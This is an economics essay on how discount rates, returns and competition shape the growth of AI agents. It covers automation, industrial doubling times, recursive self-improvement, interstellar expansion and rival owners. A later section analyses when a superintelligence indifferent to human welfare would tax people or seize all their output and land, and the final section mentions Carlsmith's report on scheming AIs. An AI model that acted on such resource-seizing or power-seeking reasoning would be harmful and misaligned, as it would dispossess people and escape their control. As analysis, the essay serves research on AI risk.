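Automation could change this. Suppose an agent has a hundred workers and can build factories that cost 1 unit each, need one operator, and produce 0.18 units a year. After 5% wear, the first hundred factories each earn 13% a year. Any further factory has no operator, so it produces nothing and loses 5% a year. But if the agent can build a robot operator for 0.2 units, which wears out at the same rate, a factory with its robot costs 1.2 units and still produces 0.18. It earns 15% before wear and 10% after. The return on new factories then falls from 13% to 10% after the first hundred and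 stays there. Even if the robot cost as much as the factory, the return would be 4%, enough for endless growth at ρ = 2%.

Automation removes a bottleneck in this example, but the return stays at 10% only if everything else the factories need can also multiply. Land, ore or energy could become the next bottleneck. Partial automation may not help much, because the remaining tasks can still limit output. In a 2026 conversation with Patel and the economist Alex Imas, Trammell said that in a sense nothing has been fully automated yet. If one counts the labour used to make the machines and the parts inside them, capital accounts for only about half the value of American computers and electronics.

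### Many more robots, each worth less

In the same conversation, Trammell explained why the growth in the number of machines isn't enough to determine the return on investing in them. Suppose one robot can turn into a hundred within a year. Measured in robots, the interest rate is about 10,000%. But if the price of robots collapses, the owner may gain little of what it wants. If a robot next year buys only 1/95 as much consumption as a robot buys today, the return is only about 5%.

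Trammell described Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, as the value of computation halving every eighteen months. If an agent doubled its number of computers every year while each lost value at that pace, their total value would rise by 26% a year instead of 100%. But computing prices don't always fall. Patel noted that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, because better AI models have made computing time more valuable.

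The return in the Ramsey rule is measured in the agent's own consumption, so the importance of falling prices depends on the agent's goal. A system that wants digits of pi is hardly affected, since a hundred computers calculate a hundred times as many digits as one, whatever their market price. An agent that wants performances by human ballerinas is strongly affected, because it may own a hundred times as many robots next year while the number of ballerinas stays the same. Most goals probably fall between these cases, and an agent that buys what it needs from others is more exposed to prices than one that makes everything itself.

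### How fast an automated industry could double

Few published estimates exist of how fast machines could reproduce on an industrial scale. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double its physical output roughly every year.

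The calculation uses US government tables for 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the buildings and equipment each one uses. Binder adds the robots and chips needed to replace human workers. He then uses a method by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which an economy could grow by reinvesting its output. The mix of industries that achieves this rate is heavy on machinery, materials and energy and light on consumer goods. Robots and chips are such a small part of total output that making them ten times as expensive would barely change the result.

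Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If the economy reinvests only half its output, it doubles every 20 months. Switching from fossil fuels to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

These rates apply to an economy already built around robots, and getting there would take longer. In Binder's model of the transition, today's economy takes several years to double its overall production after AI that can do human work arrives. Electricity generation needs so much equipment that it takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

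Yearly doubling corresponds to a return of about 69% a year under continuous compounding, and a return that high would also change the effect of a deadline. At a 10% return, a perfectly patient logarithmic agent with a five-year task never grows its stock, because growth requires more than 1/r, or ten years, before the deadline. At 69%, 1/r is about seventeen months, so the same agent grows its stock for three and a half years, to more than three times the starting level. An agent with θ = 2, ρ = 1% and no deadline would reinvest about half its income, close to Binder's slower case.

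Binder's method has a respectable record over short periods. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, projected American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But Binder applies it to an economy that doesn't exist. He assumes AI that can do all human work, which he thinks current systems are not close to doing, and robots that can carry out its instructions. He argues that using 2017 production methods makes the estimate conservative, because manufacturers designed them around human workers. Leaving out the rising difficulty of extracting raw materials has the opposite effect, though mining is only about 1% of output. Trammell's point about falling prices also applies fully, since Binder measures physical output and not value.

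Present growth is slower. Robot production doubles about every three years on average across all types, according to *How fast could robot production scale up* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI finds one serious shortage, in the high-precision gears that control robots' joints. Their supply limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, some thirty times current output, although Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond. It also finds that output cannot grow much above current trends until new factories open, which fits Binder's slow start but does not show what would happen once robots build the factories.

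### Does AI research speed itself up?

Binder holds technology fixed. AI systems that improve AI might keep the return from falling, or even raise it as they get better. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion".

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that this doesn't follow even if AI can do all the research, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. They ask when progress becomes a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that it keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power.

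Algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles when a system needs half as much computing power to reach the same ability. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which in turn finds better algorithms. Growth in A accelerates if a 1% rise in A makes improvements arrive more than 1% faster. If the effect is exactly 1%, A grows at a constant rate, and if it is smaller, growth gradually fades. In industries from farming to semiconductors, past discoveries alone have had an effect well below 1%, so any acceleration would have to come from the AI systems' own contribution to research.

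Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three numbers, which must exceed 1:

- The *return to research* is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they put it at 1.
- The *effect of capability on research* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single score.
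- The *effect of efficiency on capability* is about 6.5, which means that doubling A adds about 4.5 points to the index.

The middle number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. A new model one point better than the last would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

The best available evidence suggests that each point raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes both models, later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, or about 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. Meeting the threshold would take a roughly tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

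That makes the product about 0.56, well below 1, but the margin depends on rough inputs. One estimate they list puts total algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the 9% figure would exceed. But technical workers in another survey reported productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2% to 4% a point, which is below both thresholds. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests AI is becoming more useful in research, but it also means the labs are putting in more effort for the same progress.

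*Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) is an earlier note from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, by two of its staff who also helped write the September paper. They call the calibration "very loose". They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The September paper likewise concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be strengthening.

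One reason to expect the returns on reinvestment to fade is that AI may make the easy improvements first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI research can at most double its speed. And if training a model requires two processes and AI speeds up only one, the other eventually takes up nearly all the time. In such cases, progress is fast at first and then stalls.

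METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, after people had already found many of the easy improvements. By then, 82 successive improvements had produced a 33-fold speedup. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% speedup. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 of computing each, and the agents have made only small contributions so far. The contest covers one narrow task, so it can't show how productive reinvestment is in general.

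Progress below the threshold can still be fast, but it would fade if outside inputs, which are now growing very fast, stopped growing. The 15% threshold applies to research alone, with computing power held fixed. AI companies also use revenue and outside investment to buy more computing power, which produces better models and more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that includes this loop, but they haven't yet estimated it. That condition matters more for an agent deciding how much to reinvest, because the agent chooses how much to spend on computers.

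A research acceleration might also be narrow. AI may become extremely good at optimising code while improving slowly at work whose results are harder to check, such as running a mine or a construction project. The return on investing in algorithms would then rise, while the return on most other resources would barely change.

### The limit set by the speed of light

Exponential growth quickly uses up the resources of any one place, however productive reinvestment becomes. Humanity's energy use would have to double about 44 times to equal the total output of the Sun. At Binder's yearly doubling, that would take 44 years. At 8% growth, the rate for an agent with logarithmic utility, a 10% return and a discount rate of ρ = 2%, it would take about 385 years.

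After that, the agent has to travel. Its probes cannot move faster than light, so after t years it can have reached only what lies within t light-years, a volume proportional to t³. Suppose the agent is already using the Sun's whole output when it launches probes at nearly the speed of light. To keep growing at 8% a year, it would need more stars after about 130 years than exist within 130 light-years (fewer than 40,000). If it were doubling every year, it would hit the limit before its first probe reached the nearest star.

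From then on, the growth rate can only fall. A quantity proportional to t³ grows at a yearly rate of 3/t, which is 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million. Each doubling takes 26% of the time that has already passed, so the next one takes 260 years at a thousand years and 260,000 years at a million.

Actual growth would be less smooth, as Bostrom explains in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*. It would come in bursts as probes reached nearby planets and then nearby stars. Once the probes had spread through the full thickness of the Milky Way's disc, they could expand only sideways, so resources would grow with the square of time. Over much larger distances, where galaxies are spread fairly evenly, resources would again grow with the cube of time. Eventually the accelerating expansion of the universe would put the remaining galaxies permanently out of reach, and growth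 would end.

### Would discounting end expansion sooner?

In footnote 17 of the same paper, Bostrom argues that further expansion can always be worthwhile for an agent that discounts later resources exponentially, even though the amount it can acquire grows only as a power of time. The present value of resources acquired in the far future shrinks towards zero, but so does the present value of the resources used to acquire them. If the agent launches a probe 100 million years from now, the same discount factor reduces both the value of what the probe will gain and the value of the material used to build it, apart from a constant factor.

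To test this, suppose a probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings in R units after a delay of D years. If the agent launches it in year s, the cost today is e^(−ρs) and the gain is R × e^(−ρ(s+D)). The launch is worthwhile if

R × e^(−ρD) > 1.

The launch date s has dropped out, as Bostrom claimed. A mission that is worthwhile today will be equally worthwhile in 100 million years, provided that the expected R and D are the same for later probes. But the delay D remains in the constant factor that Bostrom set aside, and that factor can be extremely small.

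Rearranging the condition gives the longest acceptable delay as ln R divided by ρ:

| Utility discount rate ρ | Longest delay if R = one million | Longest delay if R = 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,400 years | 6,900 years |
| 0.1% | 14,000 years | 69,000 years |
| 0.01% | 140,000 years | 690,000 years |
| 0.001% | 1.4 million years | 6.9 million years |

Even at ρ = 1%, the agent has plenty of time to travel from one star to the next. The nearest star is a little over four light-years away, a trip of about 42 years at a tenth of the speed of light, and building a new base there might take decades or centuries more. At each new base, the agent faces almost the same decision again. It can therefore cross the whole Milky Way, some 100,000 light-years, in steps that are each worthwhile, even though a single journey of that length would not be.

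At the first launch, an agent with ρ = 1% places little value on the distant galaxy. If its resources grow with the cube of time and it discounts each unit from the date of acquisition, 95% of the total value comes from what it acquires in the first 630 years. The rest of the galaxy adds almost nothing to its reasons to start. But once its probes are 50,000 light-years out, the next star is as worthwhile a target as the first one was at launch.

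Bostrom attached the footnote to a less obvious case, an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. Its distant resources are useful only after a long trip back, and the trip gets longer as the agent expands. The argument still holds if the agent builds each probe from material at the edge of its territory. That material would have to make the same trip home to be useful, so the delay lowers the value of the material used as much as the value of the material gained. Only the extra distance to the next star makes the mission less worthwhile. If the agent had to launch every probe from home, D would grow with distance, and expansion would stop at a definite radius.

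The argument fails when there is nowhere to stop on the way. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light-years away. Even with R = 10³⁰, a journey of 2.5 million years is worthwhile only if ρ is below about 0.003% a year. A bigger prize hardly helps, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of R: raising R from 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ moves the limit from 0.0028% to 0.0032%. The Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy about 160,000 light-years away, still requires a discount rate below about 0.04% a year with R = 10³⁰.

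Logarithmic returns barely change these limits. For an agent that already uses a whole galaxy, gaining a second one would only halve the value of each extra unit of resources, and a factor of two is negligible compared with 10³⁰.

The discount rate in this calculation includes any risk that the resources will stop serving the agent's goal. The agent would send a probe to Andromeda only if it had no impatience and the yearly chance of such a failure stayed below about one in 36,000 for two and a half million years.

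A probe must also return more than the same resources would earn at home. While the agent can still earn 10% a year there, a probe is worth sending only if R × e^(−0.1D) exceeds 1. If R is one million, the delay D can be at most about 140 years. If R is 10²⁴, which is closer to what a small probe might gain from an entire star system, the limit is about 550 years. Distant missions become more attractive as opportunities at home run out.

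An agent can also keep expanding without building up a stockpile. Stored energy earns no return, and an agent whose supply is rising expects to be richer later anyway. If it is even slightly impatient, it would use the energy from each new star as fast as it could, saving only what it needed for the next probes. A perfectly patient agent would have a reason to store some energy for after expansion ended. An impatient agent with ρ = 1% might spread through the whole Milky Way, leaving used-up stars behind it, and never send anything to Andromeda.

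## Rivals, shared resources and selection for patience

So far the agent has had its resources to itself, but when there are other agents, its growth also depends on who owns what. Patient agents gradually outgrow the rest if each has its own stock. If they all share one stock, the impatient ones take more from it, and together the agents may stop growth that any one of them would have kept up alone.

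### Separate owners

Suppose two agents with logarithmic utility each start with 100 units and earn 10% a year, but one has a utility discount rate ρ of 2% and the other 4%. The impatient agent consumes 4 units in the first year and the patient one 2, so their stocks grow at 6% and 8%. After 35 years the patient agent also consumes more. After a century it holds 298,000 units and the other 40,000, a ratio of 7.4 to 1. After 500 years the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. These ratios would be the same if both agents earned 5% or 50%, because the return cancels out.

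The impatient agent keeps getting richer, although its share of the total shrinks to almost nothing. It does worse if returns diminish. Suppose both agents own parts of the economy from the previous section, where the return falls to 4% when the total stock reaches 215 units and to 2% at 314. Once the stock passes 215 units, the impatient agent's consumption starts to fall, while the patient agent's keeps rising until the stock reaches 314.

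Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that in the long run only the most patient would have anything left to consume. *On a Simple Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting Agents* (Drugeon and Wigniolle, 2018) reports that Bewley proved this rigorously in 1982, showing that the most patient agent ends up with the whole capital stock and everyone else's consumption falls towards zero. Becker had published a milder version in 1980, in which nobody can hold negative capital. The most patient household again owns all the capital, but the others go on living on their wages, a protection that an agent unable to earn wages would not have.

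Competition between owners selects for growth, and patience is only one source of growth. Drugeon and Wigniolle show this for agents with the quasi-hyperbolic discounting described earlier, which gives every later period an extra penalty β. With logarithmic returns, the agent that spends the smallest share of its wealth eventually owns everything. An agent with β = 0.6 and a yearly discount factor of 0.99 spends 1.7% of its wealth a year, while one without the extra penalty and with a factor of 0.98 spends 2%. The first agent therefore ends up with all the wealth, even though it keeps breaking its own plans.

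A less patient agent can also grow faster if its utility function is less curved. At a 10% return, an agent with ρ = 2% and θ = 2 grows at 4% a year, while one with ρ = 4% and θ = 1 grows at 6%. The more patient agent grows faster only when the return is below 6%.

Better investing can also make up for impatience, but each extra percentage point of return offsets only one point of discount rate. A logarithmic agent grows at r − ρ, so one with ρ = 2% that earns 9% grows at 7%, faster than one with ρ = 4% that earns 10% and grows at 6%. *Evolving to the Impatience Trap* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2011) reports that Blume and Easley found in 1992 that selection in models of wealth accumulation favours patient agents so strongly that it favours them over smart ones.

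### What keeps the patient from owning everything

No family has ever owned the whole economy. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, offer death as an explanation. In their model, a fixed fraction of people die in each period, and each heir inherits the fortune but gets a new discount rate at random. Patient people accumulate wealth until they die, and their heirs are on average less patient.

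Suppose the two agents above are families. In each family, a new head takes over every fifty years and is equally likely to have a discount rate of 2% or 4%. After ten generations, the typical gap between their fortunes is about ninefold instead of 22,000-fold.

People may instead become less patient as they get richer, a possibility Andolfatto and Redekop attribute to Lucas and Stokey. The poor would then accumulate wealth and the rich would spend theirs until people with the same preferences all had the same wealth. Andolfatto and Redekop doubt this because they see no tendency for people to accumulate less as they grow wealthier.

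Taxes can also prevent concentration, but only if they fall more heavily on larger fortunes. In the example above, a tax would have to push the patient agent's return two percentage points below the other's. A flat tax on wealth lowers both agents' growth by the same amount, so the ratio between them widens as before. Trammell and Patel similarly find that capital still becomes completely concentrated in the long run under a flat tax on consumption whose revenue the state shares out equally.

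Such a tax is hard to enforce if capital can move abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. With a 5% return, the investor has twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after around a decade. With a 100% return, this takes no more than a year.

Trammell and Patel also consider a minimum rate of spending, which American law already sets at 5% a year for foundations. Both logarithmic agents above want to spend less than that, so the rule would make them grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel expect a 5% minimum to matter very little when returns are many times higher. This is true for agents with more curved utility. At a 69% return, one with θ = 2 and ρ = 1% already spends 35% of its stock a year. But the minimum would still constrain patient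 logarithmic agents, because their spending share doesn't depend on the return.

### Owners who never have enough

Under full automation, accumulating capital would no longer raise wages and lower returns as it has in the past. Trammell and Patel expect that almost everything would eventually belong to those who start richest, save the most, invest for long-run growth and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving and investing this way. A family that squandered its fortune could not earn it back by working. They add that AI agents may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy.

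A patient agent can eventually overtake a much richer impatient one. If the impatient agent above began with a thousand times as much as the patient one, it would lose its lead after 345 years. But Trammell and Patel also expect large investors to earn higher returns, partly because only they can buy into fast-growing private firms. If the richer agent earned two percentage points more than the patient one, the patient one would never catch up.

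An investor's long-run growth depends on how much risk they take. Suppose a yearly bet multiplies the stake by 2.5 or by 0.3 with equal probability. The average gain is 40%, but an investor who stakes everything each time will typically lose, because one win and one loss leave only 75% of the original amount. Staking 38% of wealth each year gives the fastest typical growth, about 7% a year. This share comes from the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

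In June 2026, Patel asked in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* whether selection would also shape what future owners want. He argued that firms and AI agents that grow will become more common, so their preferences will increasingly determine what the economy produces. Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, doubted that many owners would want to accumulate forever. He said people usually reach a point where they have enough pleasures, and much of their remaining interest in wealth comes from wanting to be admired, as with the great industrialists who ended up building libraries. He also argued that if most people had all the capital they wanted, its return would fall and the rich would consume more.

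Trammell replied that an owner who doesn't satiate will save more than one who does, and so will hold most of the wealth in the long run. Imas conceded that he had no answer if a few such owners were enough to produce this result. Trammell thought such owners had always existed, but had failed to take over because their heirs squandered the money or foundations spent it. Patel also suggested that before index funds it was very hard to own a slice of the whole economy, so heirs who missed the few investments that produced most of the growth fell behind.

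Even one owner with no limit on its desired consumption can come to hold most of the resources. Suppose 100 owners each start with 100 units, a 10% return and ρ = 2%. As in the earlier example of satiation, 99 of them want no more than 20 units of consumption a year, so their holdings stop growing at 200 units. The other has no limit, and it owns half of the total after 66 years and 94% after a century. If only one owner in a million has no limit, it owns half after about 180 years.

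Imas's point about falling returns is still a serious objection, because even an insatiable owner stops growing once its return falls to ρ, measured in what it wants. The return need not fall that far if the owner wants only more machines. Patel's extreme example was a self-reproducing probe that values each new star system mainly as material for more probes.

Trammell and Patel add that if governments capped inequality permanently, the future might belong to those with the most children instead.

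### Does evolution favour impatience?

Natural selection acts on numbers of offspring, and the theory here seems to contradict the market result. In *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, Robson and Samuelson find that selection favours discounting later offspring at the population's growth rate plus the death rate, if each individual's risks are independent of everyone else's. A child born later makes up a smaller share of a growing population, and the parent may die before having it. In a population that grows at 1% a year and has a death rate of 2%, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it yields about 3% more children.

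Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, derives a positive rate of time preference from kinship. A parent who gives something up for a child helps someone who carries only half of the parent's genes. In a population of constant size, the benefit a generation later must therefore be twice the sacrifice. This implies a long-term interest rate of ln 2 per generation, or about 2% a year.

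The conflict disappears because the two kinds of model apply discount rates to different things. In the market models, the agent with the lowest *utility* discount rate wins. In the evolutionary models, the discount rate applies to *offspring*, or in Rogers's case to consumption, both of which are closer to resources than to utility. As shown earlier, an agent with logarithmic utility discounts resources at ρ plus its own growth rate. If ρ is close to zero, that is almost exactly its growth rate, as in the evolutionary models.

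If a line of self-copying machines grows at 8% a year after losing 2% of its members to breakdowns, the evolutionary rule implies that each machine should discount later copies at 10%. An almost perfectly patient logarithmic agent that owned the machines would reinvest nearly everything, so its stock would grow at nearly 8%, and it would discount machines at 8%. It would discount a copy promised by one particular machine at 10%, because that machine might break down first. So an agent can discount resources steeply because its patience about its goal makes its resources grow fast. This reading makes sense of Hanson's 1996 remark that competition favours discount rates that match the feasible growth rate.

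Robson and Samuelson make a related distinction in a footnote between discounting offspring and the effect of consumption on the number of offspring. If each extra unit of food adds fewer children than the last, that changes how people trade food between dates, even if they discount children at the same rate.

The predicted rates are also much lower than those people show in experiments and surveys. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates as high as 12% to 20% a year. Over most of human prehistory, the population hardly grew, and yearly mortality was about 1% for ten-year-olds and 4% for sixty-year-olds. Robson and Samuelson suggest that shared risks explain part of the gap. Droughts and epidemics hit everyone at once, which slows a population's growth for the same reason that staking everything slows the growth of an investor's wealth. If such risks affect all ages equally, selection favours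 a discount rate above the sum of growth and mortality.

### Why small agents look impatient

In *Time is money*, Mell, Baumard and André (2019) offer a different explanation, which requires no risk. In their model, an individual can use resources either to reproduce or to build capital, which includes its body, shelter and tools. More capital makes the individual more productive or safer. Someone who gets a resource late loses whatever the extra capital would have produced in the meantime. Because returns to capital diminish, this loss is large for those who have little capital and shrinks as they accumulate more.

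The best strategy is to put everything into capital at first and then switch entirely to reproduction, like the agent with data centres that reinvests everything until a certain date. If capital affects only productivity, the switch comes when the marginal product of capital has fallen to the death rate. This is the modified golden rule with the death rate in place of the discount rate and no depreciation.

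Mell and colleagues try to explain why people in poverty often seem to have short time horizons. They cite a study of 53 countries in which people discounted a one-year delay by 46%, while their average risk of dying within the year was only 0.148%. The risk of dying therefore explains almost none of the discounting. The waiting cost might explain more, but their model shows only that this is possible.

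The same thing happens in the economy from the previous section. An agent with ρ = 2% demands about 10% more for waiting a year when it has 100 units, but only about 2% more when it has 314. It seems much more patient, although its utility discount rate has not changed.

### When patience makes an agent easier to threaten

Selection can favour real impatience when agents threaten one another. Levine and colleagues describe a game between farmers, who invest in crops, and sheriffs, who invest in means of punishment and demand payment. Farmers who refuse to pay are punished later. An impatient farmer cares less about this punishment, so the sheriff cannot demand as much.

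Impatience also makes farmers invest too little. Suppose crops grow with the square root of investment, and one farmer counts next period's results half as much as today's while another counts them in full. The impatient farmer gains a quarter less from farming, but a perfectly patient sheriff demands three-quarters less from a farmer known to be impatient. Others learn how a farmer behaved only at the end of his or her life, so the sheriff's smaller demands benefit the farmer's children, who inherit both the impatience and the reputation.

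Farmers evolve towards impatience under some conditions, while sheriffs always evolve towards patience because patient sheriffs invest more in punishment. Levine and colleagues note that society would be better off with patient farmers and impatient sheriffs. The result depends on others being able to recognise impatience, since being hard to threaten doesn't help an agent if nobody knows it.

### A shared stock

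Now suppose that N agents with logarithmic returns all draw on one stock, such as a fishery or a common pool of energy. The stock earns r, and each agent takes what it wants. If the others together take a share S of the stock each year, the remaining agent faces a stock that earns r − S. But a logarithmic agent consumes a share ρ whatever the return is. Every agent therefore takes ρK, and the stock grows at

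r − Nρ.

If the agents made a single plan for their joint benefit, they would take ρK between them, and the stock would grow at r − ρ. With r = 10%, ρ = 2% and 100 units at the start, the joint plan gives 8% growth and about 5,500 units after fifty years, however many agents there are. Without a joint plan, the results are:

| Number of agents | Growth per year | Stock after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
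| 1 | 8% | 5,500 |
| 2 | 6% | 2,000 |
| 5 | none | 100 |
| 6 | −2% | 37 |
| 10 | −10% | 0.7 |

With five agents, growth falls to zero, even though each would reinvest 80% of its income if it were alone. Together they consume the whole return every year, so they lose as much as the single agent in the earlier example that never grew.

Curvature doesn't change the number of agents needed to stop growth. If θ is 1 or more and everyone takes a constant share, the same reasoning gives a growth rate of

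(r − Nρ)/(1 + N(θ − 1)).

With one agent, this is the Ramsey rule. With several agents, growth is zero when their number, N, equals r/ρ, whatever the curvature. More curvature only makes the stock grow or shrink more slowly.

David Levhari and Leonard Mirman studied a similar problem, which they called a "fish war", in 1980. Two countries fish the same waters, and each country's payoff is the logarithm of its catch. The fish they leave behind multiply, but with diminishing returns. Because any fish that one country leaves may be caught by the other, each catches too many, and the lasting stock is smaller than under joint management. Diminishing returns would stop growth in this model even without competition, so competition only lowers the final level. With constant returns, competition can turn endless growth into decline.

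A shared stock also removes the long-run advantage of patience. Suppose the agents with ρ = 2% and ρ = 4% draw on the same stock. The impatient one consumes twice as much every year, and the patient one never catches up, because whatever it saves belongs to both. Selection for patience therefore depends on secure property. If the agents divided the stock and could protect their shares, the patient one would soon pull ahead.

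Patience helps agents keep an agreement. Suppose five agents agree to follow the joint plan, and to each go back to taking ρK forever if they discover that anyone has broken it. A cheater gains until the others notice and then loses the benefit of future growth. With ρ = 2%, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than 69 years. With ρ = 4% the limit is 34 years, and with ρ = 100% it is about 16 months. These limits do not depend on the return. Patient agents can therefore share a growing stock even if they monitor one another badly, provided they can agree on the plan and a cheater cannot seize the whole stock.

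### Saving to keep up with rivals

Rivalry can also make agents save too much. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to replace all human labour at some unknown date. Income from labour then goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share depends on its wealth at that moment, and in the main case a household 10% richer than another gets 10% more.

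The households have logarithmic returns, discount utility at about 1% a year, and expect productivity to grow by 30% a year once the AI arrives. Without competition for shares, the expectation of being much richer later makes them save less, and at first they run down their capital. With competition, they begin by saving about 80% of the economy's output. The one-year interest rate starts at about 10% under one set of forecasts for the arrival of AI and 16% under another, compared with 3% without competition.

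Since the households are identical and all save more, none gets a larger share of the AI labour. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all agreed to save less. The extra saving lowers the productive return on capital, but interest rates stay high because anyone who lends money instead of owning capital gives up a chance at a larger share.

Maresca admits that the saving rates are extreme and expects real-world frictions to moderate them. The model also fixes the total amount of AI labour, so a household can get more of it only if others get less. If households could build more AI systems with their savings, some of this competitive saving would be productive. The model does show that a high saving rate need not mean patience, because these households save far more than they would without rivals, even though their discount rate is the same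 in both cases.

### Would a patient superintelligence take everything?

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies similar reasoning to an AI system that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people produce, such as zinc. If people can credibly threaten to punish theft, the AI will trade. If it is too powerful to punish but people can flee to a rival AI, it will take only part of their output so that they stay.

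Thompson also considers an AI that nobody can punish or escape. It still has what the economist Mancur Olson called an *encompassing interest* in human output, because people who lose everything will produce less in future. Let S be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, s what it then gets in each later year, and T what it gets every year from a moderate tax. With a yearly discount factor γ, it prefers to tax if

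γ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, the AI taxes if γ is at least 0.74, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 30% a year. Patience makes an agent with its own stock accumulate more, but here it makes the AI take less from others. Thompson thinks such an AI would probably be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan, but a long life removes only one reason for discounting.

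A more serious problem is that Thompson's AI cannot invest the resources it takes. An AI that can should compare the two policies at its *resource* discount rate, which on its best path equals its rate of return. At a 10% return, taxing in this example is worth about 315 units today and taking everything about 148, so the AI taxes. At 69%, the return implied by an economy that doubles every year, taxing is worth 60 and taking everything 105. Even a perfectly patient AI would then take everything and invest it, unless human output also grew fast enough or people could produce something that its own investments could not.

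Thompson's bleakest case is an AI with no long-term stake, which has only one chance to take anything. Thompson argues that even this AI need not prey on people, because they can produce just enough to live on, leaving hardly anything worth stealing. If the AI is patient enough, it pays them in advance to produce more; otherwise it ignores them and they remain poor. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the AI and it is also short-sighted.

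This protection works only for things that people have yet to produce. Land, mines and power stations already exist, and an AI that wants them can take them at once, whether or not people go on working.

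## Discount factors in AI design and in theorems about power-seeking

Designers of reinforcement learning systems set impatience per step, through the discount factor γ, whereas the theory of saving uses a yearly rate, ρ. Converting one into the other requires the length of a step:

ρ = −ln γ / (length of a step in years).

With daily steps, γ = 0.99 is a discount rate of 367% a year and γ = 0.999 is one of 36.5%. If an agent's resources can double every year, its return r is 69%, and its stock grows only if its discount rate ρ is lower than that, which requires γ above about 0.9981. A logarithmic agent with γ = 0.999 spends 36.5% of its stock a year, so the stock doubles about every two years. With γ = 0.99, the agent spends so fast that its stock halves every twelve weeks.

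A quicker test is whether an agent can double its resources in less time than the weight on a reward takes to halve. If it can, growth is worthwhile, so the agent grows. The table gives the halving time.

| γ | Steps until the weight halves | If a step is a minute | If a step is an hour | If a step is a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 6.6 minutes | 6.6 hours | 6.6 days |
| 0.99 | 69 | 69 minutes | 2.9 days | 69 days |
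| 0.999 | 693 | 11.5 hours | 29 days | 1.9 years |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 4.8 days | 9.5 months | 19 years |

A designer who shortens the step from a day to an hour and leaves γ unchanged makes the agent 24 times as impatient. Many training runs also divide time into episodes, and rewards after the end of an episode don't count. If the agent itself comes to disregard those later rewards, it has a horizon as well as a discount rate. With γ = 1, it is perfectly patient but has a deadline, so it grows its stock only while the time remaining is more than 1/r.

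### What a discount factor in training does

During training, the discount factor γ determines how much credit an action gets for later rewards, and therefore which behaviour is reinforced. The trained system need not discount future outcomes at that rate. Designers often discount for reasons other than wanting results sooner. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) mentions technical limits of the algorithms, growing uncertainty about the future, and the need to avoid comparing infinite totals.

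A trained system may consider a longer horizon than the one used in its training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that language models write coherent paragraphs, even though they first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a company that trains a model on short conversations to refuse requests for help with bombs, but wants it to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. A model that learns this gives weight to events far beyond the end of any conversation it was trained on.

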